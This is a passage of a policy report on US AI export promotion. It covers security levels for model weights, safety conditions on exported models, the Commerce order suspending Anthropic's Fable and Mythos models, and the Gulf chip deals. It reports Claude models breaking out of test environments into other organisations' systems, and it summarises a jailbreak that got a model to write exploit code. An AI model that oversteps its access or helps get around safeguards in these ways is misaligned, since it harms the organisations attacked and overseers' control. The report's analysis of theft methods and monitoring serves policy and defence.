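Commerce could learn more about the effect of designation by following the companies behind the 45 applications that were not on its November list. If they win similar foreign contracts about as often as designated companies do, designation probably makes little difference. The comparison would be imperfect, because officials presumably chose the stronger proposals first and may yet designate some of the others.

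### Proposals to redirect the support

Winter-Levy and Tawil wanted officials to ask whether each deal is strategically valuable, whether it can succeed, and whether it needs the government's help. They considered a deal valuable if it had a serious customer in a geopolitical "swing state" and a use that would be costly to move to another supplier later. Officials would judge a deal's chances of success by the buyer's commitment, the business plan and the seller's record. They also wanted support to depend on basic safeguards, including customer checks, cybersecurity and measures against chip smuggling.

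The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) had made a similar case during the public consultation. Its *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) advised Commerce to welcome every market but concentrate scarce resources on those where companies invest too little relative to the country's strategic importance. Public money would go only to exports that private finance would not have delivered. CNAS also wanted help tailored to each destination and mandatory security safeguards that depend on a company's place in the stack, so that a chip seller and an app developer would face different duties. Its emphasis on lock-in differed from that of Winter-Levy and Tawil, who valued uses that are hard to switch away from. CNAS recommended common technical standards so that buyers would not depend on a single vendor, which would let them switch to another American supplier but perhaps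 also to a Chinese one.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish think tank, takes almost the opposite view of who should get the help. FDD's *American AI Exports Program* (2025) recommended prioritising close partners such as Israel, Ukraine, Japan and South Korea, whose technology could also strengthen the American military. It favoured countries with a good record on export controls and called for strict physical and cyber security from exporters. By these criteria, South Korea is one of the best places for the programme to start.

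Trusted allies are the safer destination for chips, but many of them would buy American technology anyway. Government support is more likely to change the decisions of swing states, but the risks of diversion and commercial failure are also higher there. Winter-Levy and Tawil acknowledged part of this problem themselves. Deals that need government support to happen are also the most likely to become expensive failures, and the governments of markets where China is a credible alternative are the ones that most want to keep ties with both countries. If the US government wants to support deals that would not otherwise happen, it has to accept that some projects will fail, which is difficult for a lender that must stop lending when defaults reach 2%.

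### Who will do the work?

Tailoring help to individual deals takes more staff than offering a menu. The Foreign Commercial Service has about 200 personnel and works at roughly a third of American diplomatic posts, and the July hearing raised doubts about whether Commerce and the State Department had enough people for their growing workload. Fogel replied that the service's offices cover about 95% of the world's economic output. That coverage is reasonable for a small service that promotes all kinds of exports, but it is less suited to a programme meant partly for poorer countries, whose governments, according to Kratsios, struggle most to choose among American products.

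Where the Foreign Commercial Service is absent, the State Department's economic officers handle export promotion. Witnesses at the hearing discussed a decline in Commerce's own staff and the economic officers' need for better training, according to Govly, a service that summarises congressional hearings. An earlier House hearing, in April, covered underfunding and staff shortages at the Foreign Commercial Service and whether it should stay in the Commerce Department, according to Govly's *Helping American Businesses Win Abroad* (2026).

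The State Department has built a database that tracks the deals its posts are pursuing around the world. Legis1, a site that covers Congress, asked how the system would fit with the work that Commerce's officers already do from the same embassies. A shared record could help officials avoid duplicate work and spot stalled deals. The government would still need officers who know the ministry, the local rules and the company that will run the data centre, both to win a sale and to judge whether the buyer can keep the chips secure.

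## Security standards attached to exports

A security standard has to start from a particular threat. Guards and fences can stop a thief from carrying servers out of a data centre, but they can't stop a customer in Shanghai from renting those servers over the internet. Five threats matter most for AI exports, and they call for different controls.

| Threat | Example | Most useful controls |
|---|---|---|
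| Diversion of chips | A buyer ships its servers on to a company in China | Physical protection, inventories, audits |
| Remote use by barred customers | A Chinese company rents the chips through a shell company | Know Your Customer checks, logs of use |
| Theft of model weights | A hacker or an employee copies the file | Access control, staff vetting, logs |
| Theft of data | A spy reads a hospital's records | Access control, encryption, staff vetting |
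| Sabotage | A technician tampers with a model or the cooling system | Physical protection, staff vetting, integrity checks |

Access control limits who may enter a room or log in to a system, and what they may do there. Under Know Your Customer (KYC) rules, a practice that comes from banking, a data centre checks who its customers are and who owns them. Logs record who did what and when. In an audit, an outsider compares such records with what is in the building.

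A data centre's operator has a stronger interest in some of these controls than in others. It wants to protect its customers' data because it would lose business after a leak. It has less reason to protect the model weights, since their theft mainly hurts the American developer. It might profit from diversion or from serving barred customers, so it makes little sense to leave those checks entirely to the operator.

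### The cybersecurity clause

Applicants for the Exports programme address these threats in two parts of their proposals. In the International Trade Administration's April 2026 call for proposals, the part on security measures concerns "the provided software and AI systems", which covers the theft of weights and data and some forms of sabotage.

The call covers diversion and barred customers in its part on export-control compliance. This requirement is close to what IAPS suggested in 2025, which was that Commerce at least ask for documentation of measures against diversion. But the call does not mention KYC checks by the data centre.

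When officials assess a package, they consider whether it "advances outcomes consistent with American standards". The call cites the NIST Cybersecurity Framework and NIST Special Publication 800-53B as examples, and also allows "comparable frameworks" that suit the target market. This test is looser than compliance, and the consortium needs no certificate or outside assessor. No single consideration has to settle the decision, so officials can also accept mediocre security in a package they want for other reasons. The call contains no procedure for checking the measures after designation, or for withdrawing a designation if the companies drop them.

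The call does not define "comparable", but the term is sensible because many foreign companies already follow ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and would rather not prove the same things twice. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points to official tables that match NIST's controls with those in the ISO standard, so officials could at least check a claim of equivalence control by control.

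### What the two NIST documents contain

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, publishes both documents. The Cybersecurity Framework lists results that an organisation might want from its security, under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. One result is that only authorised people can log in. The organisation decides how to achieve each result and how much effort to put into it.

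*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), describes the drawback of general frameworks of this kind. They have moved away from fixed levels of security and let each organisation set its own requirements. That makes them easy to adapt, but two organisations can follow the same framework and reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security takes. RAND thought this may be fine for a company that risks only its own money, but is a problem if the public would also suffer from a breach.

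NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B, 2020) sorts safeguards from a larger catalogue, SP 800-53, into three baselines, for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. It also includes a privacy baseline. The safeguards fall into 20 families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chain risk. American federal agencies must apply a minimum set of safeguards from the catalogue, while companies can use the baselines voluntarily. Users adapt a baseline to their own risks.

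The call cites SP 800-53B without specifying a baseline, so a consortium could meet only the low one and truthfully state that its measures comply. Other guidance varies. NIST (2026) assumed the moderate baseline in a draft on securing predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify). For unreleased model weights, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* recommends the Cybersecurity Framework, something roughly equivalent to it, or the high baseline.

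NIST did not write either document to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing model weights. The baseline for a system depends on how much harm a failure would do, and it is the same whether the likely attacker is an amateur or a state. NIST also wrote the baselines for ordinary federal systems. The government has separate instructions for national security systems, where it most expects foreign spies, so it does not rely on SP 800-53B alone to protect them.

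NIST has begun work on the gap through its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. Overlays are sets of changes that adapt the general controls to a particular kind of system. The planned overlays cover assistants, predictive systems, agents and the work of AI developers, and include protection for model weights in their own right. NIST was still developing them when it renamed the project in October 2026 to follow Trump's order on "Super Intelligence".

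### Security levels for model weights

RAND researchers interviewed more than 30 experts, listed 38 ways to steal model weights and estimated which attackers could use each one. The methods include guessing passwords, bribery, eavesdropping on a machine's electromagnetic emissions and military takeover. The researchers then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the most capable attacker that a system at that level could probably stop.

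| Level | Attacker | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access log, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Guarded data centre, keys in a management system, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access to weights, insider-threat programme, constant test attacks |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers of security |
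| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network, supervision of everyone on site, eight independent layers |

Each of RAND's security levels includes the measures of the levels below it. SL4 adds about 40 measures, one of which is compliance with FedRAMP High, a federal cloud standard that builds on NIST's high baseline. By RAND's account, then, a data centre that met even the strictest reading of SP 800-53B would have only part of the security it needs against a state.

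The limit on output can slow the theft of a model's weights even after a break-in. The weights may take up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, which a thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy in about 13 minutes. If the hardware limits output to 10 megabits per second, the same theft takes more than nine days, which gives the operator a reasonable chance of noticing. That limit still allows roughly 200,000 words of text a second, but it is too low for a busy service that produces video. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

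The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain, but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some believed that SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. RAND stressed that its levels were neither a complete standard nor a set of compliance rules.

RAND warned that model weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services use state power for operations on their own soil. Such a government could order local staff to cooperate or send police into the facility, a risk developers face less at home. A consortium might therefore need stronger security for the same model in some countries than in others, and in some places no measures a company could take would be enough.

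The levels also leave out several export threats. They concern the theft of weights, so a data centre at SL4 could still rent its chips to a barred customer. They are irrelevant to the secrecy of an open-weight model, whose weights are already public, but an operator still has to protect its copy from tampering.

### The draft standard for SL5

Industry has begun to turn RAND's highest level into detailed requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI companies, data-centre firms and government. It assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53, so a company that already uses those controls can see what it would have to add.

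The additions include a network with no outside connections and separate enclaves for the weights, with a physical limit on how much data can leave. Buildings follow rules that American intelligence agencies use for secret facilities. Staff go through up to five tiers of vetting, and two people must be present in the most sensitive areas. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough and suggest that companies may need the government's help. In a data centre abroad, many staff would be citizens of the host country, whom American officials would find harder to investigate.

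The draft is meant mainly for a company that uses its best models internally to automate AI research. An exported model has to serve customers, which is difficult on a network with no outside connections. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that serving customers at that level would need further research. The task force wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. SL5 is therefore not a realistic requirement for export packages in 2026.

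Developers may still need to improve their security at home too. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker was guessing, because companies do not publish this information.

### Four strengths of obligation

A good standard achieves little if nobody has to follow it. The legal force of a security measure depends greatly on whether it appears in an application, a contract, an export licence or an agreement between governments.

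A foreign telecoms company might run a data centre with American chips and a closed American model, under a plan to log every customer's use and every access to the weights. If the company switched off the logs after a year to save money, it would fall short even of SL1, and nobody would be able to reconstruct who used the chips while the logs were off or whether someone copied the model.

If the commitment to logging appears only in the application, which the anchor member wrote, the operator may never have promised to keep logs. Commerce can stop helping the consortium, but it cannot order the operator to resume logging. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime, but a company does not lie if it sincerely describes a plan that its customer later abandons.

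If a security standard is written into a contract, the seller can claim damages when the operator breaches it and, if the contract allows it, suspend its services. The effect of suspension depends on how much the seller still controls, and a cloud provider controls far more than a chip maker. The seller may also overlook a breach to keep a good customer. The US government cannot enforce a contract between two companies, but a public lender can include the same requirement in its loan agreement and stop disbursing the loan, or demand early repayment, if the operator breaches it.

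The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces licence conditions. Breaking one violates American export law, so BIS can revoke the licence, seek penalties and cut the operator off from future American technology, but it cannot retrieve or switch off chips already delivered. One such condition, in BIS's January 2026 rule on chips for China (published in the Federal Register), requires the final recipient to use rigorous know-your-customer (KYC) procedures that prevent unauthorised remote access. The call for proposals contains no equivalent for the packages that American diplomats promote, although China is a riskier destination than most.

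BIS can attach its conditions only to a licence, so American companies that qualify for the November 2026 exemption have to meet only the terms of the exemption. Now that the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights is gone, the chip licence is the more obvious place for a condition on the models that run on those chips.

Switching off logs could also cause legal problems under the new remote-access rule. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will supply large amounts of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or certain restricted countries, including China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. US export rules treat deliberately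 avoiding the facts as knowledge, so a company that keeps selling servers to an operator with no customer records takes a legal risk.

An agreement between governments, like those with the Gulf states, lets American officials complain to the host government and hold back approval for further chips. The host can send inspectors and, if its laws allow, order the company to resume logging, which no American agency has the power to do on foreign soil. But the host may be reluctant to act if it owns the telecoms company or wants the data centre's revenue, and American officials may not want to quarrel over logs with a government whose help they need elsewhere.

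These forms work best together because BIS has the most serious penalties, the seller deals with the operator every day, and the host government can enter the building. But each can act only after learning that the logs have stopped. The seller can notice a gap within minutes if the operator must send it logs continuously, but the gap may go unnoticed until the next audit if the logs stay in the data centre.

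### How strict should the standards be?

NIST would set the strict standards that FDD called for and revise them as threats change. They would cover contractors, communications and connected devices as well as the data centre. FDD also proposed that companies disclose foreign ownership once someone under an adversary's control holds 10%, or 5% in riskier sectors such as health care and defence. Most of the ownership tests in the call apply only to majority stakes.

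The best argument for a common minimum is that a thief needs only one copy of the weights. Suppose a developer places its model in 20 data centres. In 19 of them the risk of theft is 0.1% a year, and in the last it is 5%. If the risks are independent, the chance that someone steals the model within a year is

1 − 0.999¹⁹ × 0.95 ≈ 6.8%

Without the weak site it would be about 1.9%. Extra spending at the other 19 sites cannot make up for the weak one, and setting standards market by market makes a weak site more likely.

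Uniform rules would also keep American exporters from undercutting one another on security, and might help with some sales. Just Security noted that major foreign banks, telecoms companies and utilities may want security assurances that no ordinary commercial agreement can give them. A recognised American standard could provide some of those assurances.

The main objection is that cost and delay would lose sales. Waiting for a security assessment costs a buyer interest and revenue, just as waiting for a licence does, and a Chinese supplier may not ask for an assessment at all. Some measures also cannot be bought yet. Thiergart and colleagues write that security features in AI chips take years to develop and that current chips fall short of SL5. RAND also saw a risk that rigid lists could lead an organisation to concentrate on the listed measures and neglect its own weak points.

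The strength of this objection depends on the security level. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's approach to the techniques behind AI models, some of which a thief can learn from stolen weights. It finds that the two lowest levels impose little burden and largely match good industry practice. The third takes more work but is probably feasible for an ordinary company. The top two would change how an organisation operates and may need government support. These findings concern know-how, which is harder to contain than a file of weights, but RAND's earlier study also found that costs rise steeply with the level.

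Cost is therefore a good reason not to require SL4 everywhere, but a poor reason to set no minimum. CNAS proposed matching safeguards to a company's place in the stack, and they could also be matched to what each site holds. A data centre that stores the weights of a leading closed model might need SL3, which would require little more than developers are apparently already working towards at home. A site with only chips would need inventories and KYC checks, and a company that sells an application through an interface would mainly have to protect its customers' data.

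Some models may be dangerous enough if stolen to need SL4, which few foreign data centres could offer. Their developers can keep the weights in the United States and sell access through an interface. Foreign customers would then have to send their data abroad and rely on a service that an American company or the American government could cut off. Governments that want control over their own AI systems may refuse those terms.

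## Safety standards: what is asked of the models themselves

Safety standards concern how a model behaves, which security measures do not control. For example, a programmer at a foreign bank might ask an American model for a way into a competitor's network. If the programmer has a valid login and a clean record, guards and customer checks will not stop the request, and only the model's safeguards can.

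A model can also do harm that nobody asked for. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then got into other organisations' systems without permission.

Safety still depends on security, because a thief who copies the weights of even the best-behaved model can train its safeguards away.

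### What Commerce asks about exported models

The Exports programme has no safety standard. In its April 2026 call for proposals, the International Trade Administration does not ask applicants whether anyone has tested their models for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards the models have, who would report an incident, or how long customers will receive updates.

A few phrases in the call come close to setting a safety standard for the models. When officials consider national security, they can take account of "other risk-mitigation considerations", so they could reject a package because its model is dangerous. But applicants cannot know which precautions would be enough. Applicants must also explain who will support the package after the sale. A support plan could include better safeguards, but one that covered only server repairs would also satisfy the wording.

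Timing may explain part of the gap. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, became a pressing concern for the administration in the month the call opened, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Commerce reserved the right to modify the call by publishing a notice, so it could add a safety standard to the programme without an act of Congress.

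### American tests and foreign users

American safety expectations can still reach foreign users, because developers mostly sell abroad the same models they test and release at home. Three voluntary arrangements shape those tests.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests frontier models before release if the developer agrees. Anthropic and OpenAI have provided models since 2024, and many other leading developers joined them in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Foreign customers benefit if the developer fixes a problem CAISI finds, but a voluntary test gives them no right to see the results.

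Trump created the second arrangement on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He told agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may help officials choose those partners. The test measures only hacking abilities, so the framework might not cover a model that is mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen.

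The order does not mention use abroad, and the framework is secret. The Center for American Progress reported that the administration finalised it in early August but declined to publish it. It was still unpublished in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a buyer's own government may be unable to test a model before release.

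The third arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. As Mascellino describes it, the Accord has four layers:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep it from hacking into systems.
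- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An external auditor or evaluator assesses them independently.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The companies later agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports them and lists Musk's company as SpaceX. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

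The auditors will assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so weak controls that work as designed could pass. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wrote of a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who audits the auditors. The question is reasonable, though Desai has a commercial interest in the answer because she runs a firm that sells such assessments.

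The quoted text does not mention exports. A developer's controls would presumably cover its foreign customers too, but many exporters do not develop frontier models. Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce lead export packages, and none signed. Their packages may contain a signatory's model, which the three companies can fine-tune for another language or connect to a ministry's records. The customer then receives a different system from the one the developer tested.

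### How Commerce stopped two models

Trump specified in the June order that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two models through export controls.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours in total helping to test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

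Researchers at Amazon then found a way around those safeguards. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm on 12 June. He ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

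Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. An anonymous source cited in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* said the company had 90 minutes to do so and had received no earlier warning of a security threat.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos without a licence, and on 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a small AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account,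 considered both extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards
- to warn them quickly about serious ways around the safeguards
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a common but voluntary standard for the industry

It is unclear whether the government demanded these commitments in return for lifting the order. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick cited a commitment by Anthropic on "protocols and standards" but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that he also reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements again.

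### The legal basis and the stated reason

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for an item that poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries.

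BIS gives this kind of notice privately, in an "is informed" letter. Commerce has often sent such letters to chip exporters about particular Chinese customers. No earlier letter had covered every foreign national in the world, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

Mayer Brown found two other new features in the order. Commerce treated the model itself as a controlled technology, whereas the Diffusion Rule had covered only weights. It also treated access through an interface as an export, although BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce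 had exceeded its authority.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This reason matches the wording of the regulation, but he did not explain why these two models posed the risk. Anthropic said that the letter contained no details and that it had received only oral evidence of the technique that caused concern.

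### A decision without a published standard

Anthropic's best argument against the order was that other models could do what Fable had done. Every other model the company tested on the same tasks could reproduce the exploit, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order did not deprive Chinese intelligence of anything in Amazon's report. Officials may have worried more about what a broader bypass would expose than about those particular flaws, since Fable and Mythos share an underlying model. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government's concern a factual basis, even though the order's worldwide scope had no precedent.

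The public could not judge which side was right, because Commerce had not published any test that Fable had failed. On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties asked the department what criteria and evidence it had used, whether it had evaluated other models by the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

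Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered similar questions at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, which was done by CAISI, another part of the department. Other departments had not reviewed the order, and he said the law did not require them to. Kessler expected the government to develop more rules for frontier models, but he did not describe any standard that Fable had failed to meet.

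He also said that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they avoid the voluntary framework. OpenAI had already limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request. It released the model widely only after the administration agreed in July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto involuntary licensing regime, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it "arbitrary" and "post-hoc". The Center for American Progress accepted that another administration might legitimately have acted against Mythos, but objected to the secrecy and the lack of congressional authority.

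The order showed exporters that Commerce can withdraw a model from every foreign customer because of its safeguards. At the time, the department was also inviting companies to put their models on a menu for foreign buyers. A company planning a package now knew that its model might be withdrawn suddenly, but not which tests would prevent this. Some foreign governments and developers soon responded by promoting alternatives.

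### What a safety condition could contain

A more predictable policy would set out the requirements before the sale, as other governments already do to some extent. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) note in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks, test their models against attack and report incidents. China requires a security assessment and a filing before a model is offered to the public, and more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025.

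Together with Anthropic's commitments and the Accord, these rules suggest six items for a safety condition on exports:

1. **Capability tests.** Independent testers check how much the exported version, including any fine-tuning, helps with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.
2. **Safeguard tests.** Experts try to get around the safeguards, in the customer's language as well as in English.
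3. **Monitoring.** Someone watches for repeated attempts at misuse. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days for this purpose.
4. **Incident reports.** The developer and the operator inform named authorities within a fixed time.
5. **Updates.** The operator installs improved safeguards by a deadline.
6. **Suspension.** Someone has the power and the technical means to switch the model off, under published criteria.

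How many of these items would work depends on the form of export.

| Item | Access through an interface | Weights hosted abroad | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, before publication |
| Safeguard tests | Yes | Yes, on the installed system | Of little use, as users can remove safeguards |
| Monitoring | By the developer | By the operator, or by the developer if it receives the logs | Only where a known company runs the model |
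| Incident reports | Yes | If the operator cooperates | Only from known companies |
| Updates | Immediate | If the operator installs them | Users can ignore them |
| Suspension | Within hours | With the operator's help or a technical lock | No |

Safety standards are easiest to apply when users access a model through an interface, because the developer keeps control of the model and American officials can easily reach the developer. In June, Anthropic shut down two models the same day and replaced a safeguard within three weeks.

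Monitoring matters because even a good safeguard fails occasionally. Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of attempts to obtain dangerous help, and the attempts are independent. Someone who can try 100 times has a good chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the developer notices and closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. A safeguard's test score is therefore of little use without the number of attempts an attacker can make.

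When a foreign operator hosts the weights, safety depends much more on the operator. Classifiers like Fable's are separate from the model, so an operator could run the model without them, perhaps to save computing power or because customers complain about refusals. An export condition would have to cover the whole system and require tests after installation. Some security measures would also make safety harder to maintain. An isolated network protects the weights from thieves, but it keeps the developer from seeing misuse and delays updates. The operator could monitor use itself, as long as someone checks that it does. Local monitoring might also suit a health ministry that would not let an American company keep its data for 30 days.

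The last chance to impose an effective condition on an open-weight model is before its weights are published. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work after that only at the right chokepoints. Testers should therefore assume that users will remove the safeguards, and measure what the model can do without them. If the model is too dangerous in that state, better safeguards will not help much, and officials should not promote it. The Exports programme could require the American company that services an open-weight model to monitor and update it, but this would protect only against misuse by that company's customers.

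American law may also limit what the government can demand. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that Supreme Court rulings have left the government little room to regulate open-weight models. It is unclear whether weights count as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. A condition on the Exports programme's help would probably be easier to defend than a licence requirement, because a developer that rejected the condition could still publish its model.

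### Who decides what is safe?

Developers and governments do not agree on what safety standards a model must meet. Anthropic says that the industry has no common way to measure the severity of a jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, using four criteria: how much the technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work.

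Tests, incident reports and updates are worth having even before anyone agrees on a pass mark. But if officials can suspend a model without any published threshold, exporters face the same uncertainty as in June. Commerce could start with a crude rule, for example that an exported model must not give attackers much more help than models anyone can already download, but that rule would become more permissive whenever someone published a more dangerous open-weight model.

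Foreign governments may also object to American officials deciding which models are safe for their citizens. Some are building the capacity to judge for themselves. Germany is setting up an AI safety institute, though LawAI describes its scope as unsettled, and Britain's institute took part in testing Fable. Commerce could accept such institutes' results, much as it accepts "comparable" cybersecurity frameworks. That would help Germany and Britain more than a poorer country without an institute, which would still depend on American tests. Such a country would need at least to see the results, so a classified benchmark would be of little use to it.

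The most troubling objection, raised by critics on the left and right, is that a safety test could become a test of political opinion. Kimmitt wants the world's AI to rest on American "values" as well as American technology. The Center for American Progress points to the administration's order against "woke AI" and fears that officials will secretly demand changes to a model's answers before they allow its release. The James Madison Institute warns against holding models "hostage for political concessions", such as making a developer explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. China's system combines pre-release review with content controls, which shows that one procedure can check both safety and political content.

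Limiting the standards to a narrow list of dangers would reduce this risk. Governments with very different politics can agree that a model should not help people attack a power grid or make a nerve agent, and the Accord already covers cyber, biological and chemical threats. The Center for American Progress also proposes mandatory disclosure and judicial review whenever the government restricts a model. Publishing the standards would matter especially for exports, because foreign buyers cannot tell whether a secret standard contains political demands.

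## Agreements between governments: the Gulf chip deals and Pax Silica

The US government can ask more of the Gulf states than of applicants to the Exports programme. The Gulf states want thousands of American chips and cannot lawfully get them without a licence, so they will accept conditions that few exporters would accept in return for a trade officer's introductions. The US government also deals directly with the state, which often owns or backs the company buying the chips.

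The licence gives Washington leverage because the buyers have few alternatives. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* pointed out that only the United States could supply high-end chips to the Gulf on a large scale. Controls on chipmaking tools limit the number and quality of the chips that Chinese firms can make. The article recommended that continued access to American chips depend on commitments from the Gulf states.

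This leverage shrinks as the chips arrive. Suppose Washington agrees to license 300,000 chips in three equal yearly batches. A buyer that breaks the rules after the first batch could lose the other 200,000. After the last batch, it could lose only access to later generations of chips. That loss still matters because chips age quickly, but the buyer may hope to settle the dispute before it needs new ones. Conditions therefore have the most force when deliveries are spread out and each needs a new approval.

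American officials also want investment, minerals and military help from the same governments. Asking for more of these in return for chips may limit the security conditions they can ask for.

### Microsoft and G42

The Gulf deals follow a pattern set in 2024 by a partnership between Microsoft and G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Biden administration as supporting the partnership while restricting the spread of AI in other ways, such as by expanding its chip controls in 2023. CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* describes the administration's permission for the partnership as grudging. The administration set strict security requirements, and G42 had to cut its ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers.

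That condition went far beyond data-centre security, because it affected whom a foreign company could hire and buy from. The Exports programme places no similar condition on buyers. According to CEPA, the arrangement with G42 later inspired the Diffusion Rule, in which BIS tried to turn an agreement with one company into rules for most of the world.

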